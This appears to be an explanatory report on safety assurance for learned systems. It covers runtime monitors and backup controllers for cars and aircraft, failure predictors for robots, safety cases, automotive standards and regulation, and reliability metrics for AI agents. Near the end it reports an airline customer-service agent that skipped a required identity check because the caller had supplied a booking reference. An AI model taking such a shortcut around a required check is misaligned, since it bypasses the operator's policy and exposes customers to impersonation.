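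*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The safeguard worked without any model of how the pilot, the unproven controller in this case, made decisions.

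### When the monitor has to switch

A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup controller could still prevent a crash if the policy took one more action.

For the braking car, the backup is full braking. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a = 7.93 m/s² the deceleration under full braking, Δ = 0.05 seconds the time between checks and τ = 0.1 seconds the delay before the brakes take hold. We assume again that the car holds its speed when it isn't braking. The policy may stay in control as long as

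d ≥ v(Δ + τ) + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s, the right-hand side is 2.25 + 14.19 = 16.4 metres. Each check then works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a braking command.
2. The monitor obtains d and v and tests the condition.
3. If the condition holds, the car carries out the policy's command. By the next check it will be at most 0.75 metres closer, so full braking will still be enough.
4. If the condition fails, the backup brakes fully. The condition held at the previous check, so at least 15.7 metres remain. The car needs 1.5 metres for the delay and 14.2 to stop.

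If the condition holds at the start, the car never hits the obstacle, even if the policy never brakes. Developers can therefore update the policy without repeating the proof.

The proof holds only if the car can brake as hard as the monitor's settings assume. If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, the backup takes over too late and the car hits the obstacle. Assuming a deceleration of only 5 m/s² at all times would be safer, but the backup would then take over 8 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

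For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, for example with the reachability methods of the previous section, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is usually easier, but its forecasts become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace proving in advance that the backup is safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the policy. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional design never does this. The paper proposes returning control and retraining the policy on its mistakes.

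### How much risk remains

Suppose the policy alone would cause 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, or 100 per million hours. The monitor misses 1 in 100 of the situations that would lead to one, and the backup fails 1 time in 1,000 when the monitor calls on it. If these failures are independent, the remaining rate is

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about one accident per million hours.

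The calculation changes if there are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Let c be the share of the policy's failures whose cause also disables the monitor or the backup. All of those end in accidents, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × [c + (1 − c) × 0.011].

| Share with a common cause | Accidents per million hours | With a monitor that misses only 1 in 1,000 |
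|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 10.2 |

At 5%, common causes account for five of the six remaining accidents, and making the monitor ten times better prevents less than one.

These shares are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Even if investigators could always recognise a common cause, they would need to see 300 policy failures with no common cause to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. At this policy's failure rate, 300 failures would take about 3 million hours of driving.

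Monitors and backup controllers may fail for the same reasons as the policy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results suggesting that engineers can't assume perception networks fail independently, even when the networks use different sources of data. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a car detects that its steering has failed and brakes to a stop, but the slippery road that caused the steering failure also makes the brakes less effective.

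### The monitor needs its own view of the road

The switching condition uses the distance d. If d comes from the policy's own camera network and that network misses the obstacle, the monitor registers a clear road and the condition holds until impact. The proof is still correct, but the value of d supplied to it is wrong. Waymo's onboard layer checks trajectories against objects that the main model outputs. Such a check can catch a bad plan for passing a listed object, but detecting an object missing from the list requires a different source of information.

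*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard with its own source of perception, a conventional program that finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This sets a maximum speed. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would be guaranteed to detect a half-metre-high obstacle only within 20 metres. The switching condition would then limit the braking car to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h).

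Bansal and colleagues tested the safeguard in a driving simulator. They recorded a learned driving model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, as if the model had missed it. The car crashed in all ten runs without the safeguard and in none of the ten with it. This shows that the safeguard works for a stationary obstacle in clear daylight, but its guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the car's path.

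### Rules for moving traffic

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which covers moving traffic by assuming limits on what other road users will do. For example, it requires a car to keep enough distance to stop without hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front one can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. Before braking, it covers up to 7.75 metres and reaches up to 16 m/s. It then needs up to 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop. The front car needs at least 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres.

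If the perception system overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated gap is 4 metres too short. If it misses the front car, the rule requires no gap. RSS can therefore show only that a plan is cautious around the traffic the car has perceived.

The 2017 paper acknowledges that, without further assumptions, checking the sensing would take more than a billion hours of driving, which is like recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It relies instead on sensors that rarely make the same mistake. If each of two sensing systems misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 100,000, and the misses are independent, both miss one in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The paper allows for some dependence and treats missed objects and phantom ones separately, which helps because fog might make a camera miss a car but make a lidar report one that isn't there. However, testers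 can't count joint misses to confirm that the dependence is limited, because joint misses are as rare as the failures that the argument was meant to save them from counting.

### Signs that a network is wrong

A monitor without an independent sensor can still look for signs that the network's output is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most such monitors use statistics because rules about individual neurons mean little for the safety of the whole system.

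Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for its training images. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z contains the numbers for the new image, μ their averages over the training images, and Σ how they vary together. Suppose two such numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, D² is 4.2. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D² is 80, because the two numbers hardly ever move apart. But an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily a dangerous one. A lorry in an odd colour could set off the alarm, while an overlooked obstacle might leave the numbers looking like those for an empty road.

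A network can also predict its own uncertainty, by giving a standard deviation σ with each estimate μ. The usual training objective is to minimise

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where y is the true value. On average this is smallest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so the network learns how large its errors tend to be on images like those in training. On other images it may be confidently wrong.

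### Checking a runway against its known shape

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, therefore add a physical consistency check. Their system estimates an approaching aircraft's position and orientation from an image of the runway:

1. A network locates the runway's four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
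2. A program finds the position and orientation of the aircraft that best fit those corners, given the runway's real dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there.
4. It adds up the squared differences between the two sets of corners, scaled by the predicted standard deviations.

The corners provide eight numbers, and fitting position and orientation uses six of them, leaving two degrees of freedom. If the errors are normal and as large as predicted, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms for 1% of images. GPS receivers use a similar method to detect a faulty satellite signal.

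Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images and evaluated them on 1,261 others. All versions ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The one used for the check located corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels, but its predicted standard deviations should have been about 20% larger. By the formula above, that error alone would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to about 4%. At 30 images a second, even a 1% rate would mean a false alarm about every three seconds, so a working system would need to use a much higher threshold or require several alarms in a row.

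To test the check, they altered the predictions to place the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for ordinary cases. This is good evidence that the check can detect one large, artificial fault, but it doesn't give a detection rate for the network's own mistakes. Valentin and colleagues also point out that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, some wrong position fits the predicted corners exactly and the check finds nothing.

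### Setting the alarm threshold

The scores from a learned failure predictor follow no known distribution, so engineers can't use a chi-squared alarm threshold. They can set the threshold from data with split conformal prediction. They run the trained predictor on n successful rollouts not used in training and record the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful rollouts, they set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

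The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose the new successful rollout is exchangeable with the n calibration rollouts, meaning that every order of the n + 1 is equally likely. Its highest score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, so the probability of a false alarm is

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration rollouts and α = 5%, k is 95. A false alarm occurs only if the new score is among the five highest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%.

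The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For a particular set of 99 rollouts, the actual false-alarm rate will typically be between 2% and 10%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of rollouts would satisfy it without detecting anything. When monitors are combined, their limits add up. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold, so a 5% limit on each would guarantee only that the combined false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

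Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose successful rollouts in daylight have normally distributed scores, and 5% of them exceed the alarm threshold. If dusk raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases to 26%. If dusk lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms nearly disappear, but the monitor may miss more failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, states that its guarantee depends on exchangeability.

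### Predicting robot failures

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network, VLA-TuG, to predict failures from a VLA's internal numbers. Unlike earlier detectors, it learns from each failed rollout only up to the failure, because the rest shows the failure itself rather than what led to it. They tested it on 3,180 rollouts, in which Google's Gemini model had labelled the moment of each failure.

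The table shows the share of failures that each of three detectors caught by the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. SAFE-LSTM is an earlier learned detector. The third detector compares the Mahalanobis distances to past failures and past successes.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 75.1% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
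| Simulation, new tasks | 47.9% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| Simulation, new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

Random alarms would score about 20%, so even the best of the three methods barely beats chance on a new task with a real robot. The distance method is best on familiar tasks in simulation but worse than chance on a new skill. An alarm counts as timely even if it comes at the moment of failure, so these figures don't show how many seconds a robot would have to react. The VLA in the larger simulated benchmark computes new actions only every 0.4 seconds, so a warning one step ahead leaves little time.

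Podolinsky and colleagues also choose thresholds that limit both false alarms and missed failures, with 90% confidence. If the data can't support the limits, the method gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. In the runs that produced a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs on new tasks. A conformal method met its false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. Because the conformal method limits only the average false-alarm rate, one would expect its limit to hold in a little over half of all runs, so only the drop on new tasks is a real weakness.

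### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that warned about every input would make a network safe but useless, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes. False alarms matter more as the policy improves, because they make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose a detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful rollouts. If the robot fails in half of its rollouts, 75% of alarms are genuine. If it fails in 1%, only 3% of alarms are genuine, and an operator will probably start to ignore the detector.

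Bansal and colleagues measured how unnecessary braking by their lidar safeguard affected route completion. When they placed the undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the unprotected car completed all ten routes. The protected car completed only one, because the safeguard had no lane information and often braked for the harmless obstacle. They then let the safeguard use the learned model's lane detection, so that it only eased off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. The car completed seven routes, still without a collision.

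This makes a trusted component depend on an unproven one. Bansal and colleagues prove that it preserves the original guarantee if obstacle detection is the only function that fails. They rule out using any output that feeds the obstacle detector, since a single fault could then disable both the detector and its safeguard. Lane detection doesn't feed the obstacle detector, but here both rely on the same learned model and sensor data, so one cause could still corrupt both. If that happened, by their formulas, the safeguard would protect less well than it would without the lane information.

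### Is stopping always safe?

Needless stops can also cause accidents. Suppose false alarms stop a car once every 1,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of these stops causes another vehicle to hit it from behind. That adds one crash per million hours, about as many as the safeguards failed to prevent in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent failures. Even to keep false stops this rare, a monitor that makes 20 checks a second must raise no more than one false alarm in 72 million checks.

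A backup controller has to bring the system to a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give standing still as an example for ground vehicles, circling for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. For a car, standing still is safe only if the surroundings stay harmless. A car that stops in rising water may be swept away, and one that stops on a level crossing has to move again. Stopping can also prolong harm, as when a robot arm freezes while pressing on somebody's hand.

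Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, emphasises detecting when a system has left its operational design domain and triggering a safe fallback. Choosing that fallback is difficult because the better ones need more perception. Braking in the lane needs almost none. Pulling over is usually safer on a fast road, but the car has to find a free shoulder and check the traffic beside and behind it, which it may be unable to do if a perception failure triggered the fallback.

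## How does the evidence become a decision to deploy?

Tests, proofs and backup controllers all leave some risk, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is small enough to let the car on the road. Carmakers have long based such decisions on functional safety, which deals with harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018.

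### From a hazard to a target rate

Engineers first list the hazards, such as the braking car failing to brake for an obstacle. For each hazard, they rate the severity of the possible harm from 1 to 3, exposure to situations where it could happen from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of avoiding it from 1 to 3. A hazard rated zero on any scale is left out of the scheme. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest, 9 at C, 8 at B and 7 at A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

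A failure to brake at 15 m/s could kill someone (rated 3), and the car often meets obstacles (rated 4). Without a driver, nobody can step in (rated 3), so the ratings total 10 and the hazard is at level D. If a driver were present and at least 99% of drivers could brake in time, the last rating would be 1 and the hazard would be at level B. Removing the driver therefore raises the requirement by two levels, even if the software is the same.

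The level determines how much evidence the engineers need. At level D, random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out chip, must not cause the hazard more than once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year would reach that limit with one such failure every 20 years. Engineers can estimate these rates from data on the components. Software doesn't wear out, so ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for it and relies on careful development instead. Developers have to trace every safety requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. At level D, the tests should also cover every condition in the code that can change a decision.

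This approach fails for a neural network. The code that runs one is mostly multiplication and addition, so a developer might reach nearly full code coverage with one photograph of an empty road. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement "detect pedestrians". ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, but a network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may be running exactly as its developers built it.

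### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), and they look for unknown ones by testing. For Waymo, deep water on a fast road may have been an unknown hazard until April 2026. The standard provides no way to count the unknown hazards that remain, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

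ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats data sets as engineered parts with their own requirements, which partly makes up for developers being unable to trace a learned system's requirements to code. For example, a developer can't trace "detect wheelchair users" to particular weights, but can require enough images of wheelchair users at different distances and in different light. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional standard that ISO has to review within three years.

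In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on what it calls learning assurance requires tests to cover the whole ODD and test data to be representative. Stefani and colleagues describe a case study in which EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace divided an ODD into parts and checked that each contained enough examples. They judged this by looking at a chart, and didn't specify how small the parts should be. The guidance covers only AI that assists people or works with them, so it doesn't yet provide a route to approval for an aircraft that flies itself. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard on machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

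UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, from 2023, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment.

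### A safety case for the braking car

Safety cases divide one large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly. Engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links each claim to its subclaims and evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in this notation for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar. The evidence included checks on the neural networks that interpret the sonar images and on parts of the closed loop.

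Suppose the top claim for the braking car is that it hits a stationary obstacle in at most 10 of every million approaches. The ODD is dry roads in daylight at up to 15 m/s, and the car brakes fully once the estimated distance falls to 18 metres. The test results in this table are invented.

| Subclaim | Failures allowed per million approaches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: within 18 metres of the obstacle, the estimated distance is never more than 1 metre too long | 5 | 600,000 approaches with measured true distances and no larger error |
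| Control: the car stops in time if the other three subclaims hold | 0 | A calculation |
| Delay: the brakes are fully on within 0.12 seconds of the image | 2 | 1.5 million timed runs on a test bench, all on time |
| Operating conditions: the car stays within its ODD and can brake at 7.93 m/s² | 3 | 1 million recorded approaches, all within these limits |

The control calculation is the earlier one that used the perception contract, with the delay added. The car is certain to brake in response to the first image it takes within 17 metres of the obstacle, and it takes that image at least 16.25 metres away. The car travels 1.8 metres during the delay, which leaves at least 14.45 metres. This is enough, because the car needs 14.2 metres to stop.

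The sample sizes come from the rule of three. The allowed failures add up to 10. Adding them is valid even if the failures share causes, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. But each of the three test results holds with only 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong could be as high as 15%. Reducing that to 5% would take about 37% more approaches in each test.

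Perception is the weakest part of this case. Few developers could afford 600,000 approaches with an instrumented car, so developers would run most of them in simulation and then need evidence that the simulator is accurate. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware exposed its limitations.

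A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. Suppose all the perception tests took place around midday, so none had low sun. In the earlier example of low sun, the car crashed in 100 of every million approaches, ten times the limit. The developer could answer by restricting the ODD to times when the sun is at least as high as it was in the tests. The car can calculate the sun's height from its clock and location, so this restriction doesn't depend on the camera that the sun might blind. But it doesn't help with sunlight reflected from a glass building, so the top claim remains unproven until the developer tests for that too.

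### How Waymo structures its case

Waymo described its method in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support this claim, Waymo groups hazards by where they arise. Architectural hazards, such as a failed sensor, come from the vehicle and its hardware. Behavioural hazards, such as pulling out too close to a cyclist, come from how the car drives. Operational hazards, such as a passenger getting out into traffic, come from running the service. Waymo assesses both whether the argument supports the top claim and whether each piece of evidence is good enough for its role in the argument.

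This structure has an advantage over a single crash rate, because a low average can't make up for a known hazard that nobody has dealt with. The decision is still largely internal to Waymo, whose safety board decided on the recall over flooded roads and also has a role in approving releases. Outsiders can check the crash statistics and the published method, but the 2023 paper doesn't contain the complete argument and its evidence.

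### A retrained model is a new system

When programmers correct one function in ordinary software, they can often show which other functions the change affects. Retraining can change any of a network's weights, so a network retrained to recognise floodwater may also respond differently to pedestrians.

Some evidence remains valid when a developer replaces the network. For the braking car, this includes the control calculation and the brake tests. It also includes the delay tests if the new network has the same size and structure and runs on the same computer. The perception tests are no longer valid, because they measured the old network's errors. A developer can therefore save a lot of work by separating claims about the network from claims about everything else. This is harder with an end-to-end system, because perception and control change together.

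Regression testing reruns old tests on the new version. Suppose the new version passes 40 scenarios that the old one failed, but fails 10 that the old one passed. It has 30 fewer failures, but the developer must still examine the 10 new ones because one of them may involve a child. If the new version fails none of 100,000 scenarios that the old one passed, the rate of new failures is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound holds only if the scenarios are a random sample and the developer did not train the network on them.

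Developers then usually release the new version to a small part of the fleet first. At a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 13 million miles with the new version to have an 80% chance of noticing that it had doubled the rate. The whole fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks, but 5% of the fleet would take 16 months. Either way, a release that doubled the rate would cause about nine extra injury crashes over that distance. A staged release mainly limits the harm while people investigate. In a week, the full fleet would drive nearly 4 million more miles on the suspect software, and 5% of it would drive fewer than 200,000. Operators can notice problems sooner by also counting more frequent events, such as hard braking, but these may not be correlated with injuries.

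Authorities are less prepared for updates than operators are. EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, has sections on identifying software and on extending an approval after a modification, but Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic vehicle inspections were designed for simpler machines. The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a system for continuous monitoring.

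### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator, NHTSA, sets standards and investigates vehicles on sale that appear not to meet them. European countries use type approval, in which an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

Tesla's Cybercab shows how self-certification works for a car without a driver. Tesla put the first few into paid service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal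 Safety Standards*, 2026). NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and marked the whole file confidential. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab fails any standard (UA.News, *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*).

Amazon's Zoox has been through the same process. In 2022 it certified its own robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, and NHTSA began investigating in 2023 (Gear Live, 2026). Zoox later applied for an exemption, and NHTSA granted one in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles (Gastelu, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*). Tesla has not applied for an exemption. Koopman told reporters that a dispute with Tesla could last for years while its cars remained on the road (IBTimes Australia, *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*).

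The audit concerns the Cybercab's equipment far more than its driving. Tesla could show that a car without a brake pedal is legal without showing that its neural networks recognise pedestrians. NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors to remove obstacles to driverless cars, but the new standards won't test the driving either. If the software proves dangerous, the agency can investigate it as a safety defect and seek a recall, but by then the cars will already be in service.

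Before fully automated vehicles can be sold, an EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires their makers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk and to run a safety management system. In June 2026, a UN forum went further and adopted common rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and must also keep monitoring performance after release.

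The forum adopted a regulation for countries with type approval and a parallel text that also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This seems right for learned systems, because developers could train a network to pass any fixed test. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and because countries under the agreement recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority. The UN forum's experts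 have been writing guidance to make decisions more consistent.

Neither self-certification nor type approval guarantees a good decision. Waymo built its strong safety record under American self-certification, and a type-approval authority can approve a bad safety argument. But the clear advantage of type approval is that someone other than the manufacturer has to read the argument before the public is exposed to the risk.

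### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who are told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. The official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed all 14 people aboard, supports her argument. The review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it.

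Retraining makes this bias easier to act on. Suppose a network is too dangerous to release but has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If the developer retrains it 20 times without making it safer and tests each version independently, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. A safety case that reported only the passing test would look sound, even though the network was still too dangerous to release.

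Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct for this. A reviewer who saw the record of all the tests would discount the one success. Defeaters also help by giving reviewers a recognised way to record objections, which the developer then has to answer. This is a good reply if the reviewers have enough access and don't depend on the developer's approval. Independence in name is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom the review criticised for failing to do its job. In the Cybercab audit, NHTSA's staff can read Tesla's whole reply, but outside engineers can't check it for mistakes unless the agency's chief counsel rejects the request for confidentiality.

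## Do failure-rate and robustness tests carry over to general AI agents?

Among general AI agents, the computer-use agent is the most similar to a driverless car. It takes a screenshot, interprets it with learned vision, and then clicks or types, which changes what the next screenshot shows. Nobody can specify in pixels what a "Confirm purchase" button looks like, and one wrong click can take the agent to a page unlike any in its training data. Testers can still run it on many tasks and count its failures, as they do with cars and robots, but to calculate a failure rate they first have to decide what counts as a failure and what to divide the number of failures by.

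### What replaces the mile?

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that AI agents have no fixed distribution of demands to which this probability could apply, because they may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls (the agent's requests to other programs). They add that operators rarely record exposure, so nobody can turn their incident counts into incident rates.

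The choice of unit can change which agent looks safer. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The first fails 20 of them and takes 10 actions per task, while the second fails 30 and takes 50 actions per task. The first agent has the lower failure rate per task, at 2% against 3%, but the second has the lower rate per thousand actions, at 0.6 failures against 2. Crash rates for cars are measured in miles, which have a fixed length, but a developer can lower an agent's failure rate per action by splitting the same work into more actions. Failure rates per hour of running time have a similar defect because they favour slow agents.

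Tasks are therefore the better unit for measuring failure rates, as long as the tester specifies which tasks. A failure rate per task applies to a particular mix of tasks, just as a crash rate applies to a particular mix of dry and snowy roads, and an agent's users can quickly change which tasks they give it.

### What counts as a failure?

A crash is usually obvious, but an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's customer service agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. No harm resulted because the caller was the real customer, but someone who had guessed the reference could have exploited the same shortcut.

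Pan and colleagues would count policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, whatever the result. They would also count a correct answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning. This is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. If an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help, they count that as a success. This is sensible, but an agent that always asked for help would never fail, so testers also need to count needless requests, as they count a monitor's false alarms.

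Benchmarks mostly avoid these questions by checking only the final result. In τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated airline customers, an agent succeeds only if the database ends up in a specified state. GAIA has questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and the agent's answer must match the answer key. Even these simple checks can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If 1% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time, and no number of runs can show that it is 99.9% reliable.

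### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Same outcome; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
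| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success after tool faults, format changes and rewording, each relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations |

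The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Outcome consistency for a task is 2A − 1, where A is the probability that two runs have the same outcome. For a task with success rate p, this equals (2p − 1)². The score is 0 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, two runs have different outcomes 18% of the time, so A is 0.82 and the score is 0.64.

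The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made tools fail or changed data formats. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and had another model, GPT-4o, check the records for broken rules.

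They conclude that over 24 months of development, accuracy improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, compared with 79.5% and 0.89 on τ-bench.

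The dimensions also improved unevenly. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at discrimination, which is distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

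### Do the metrics measure what they should?

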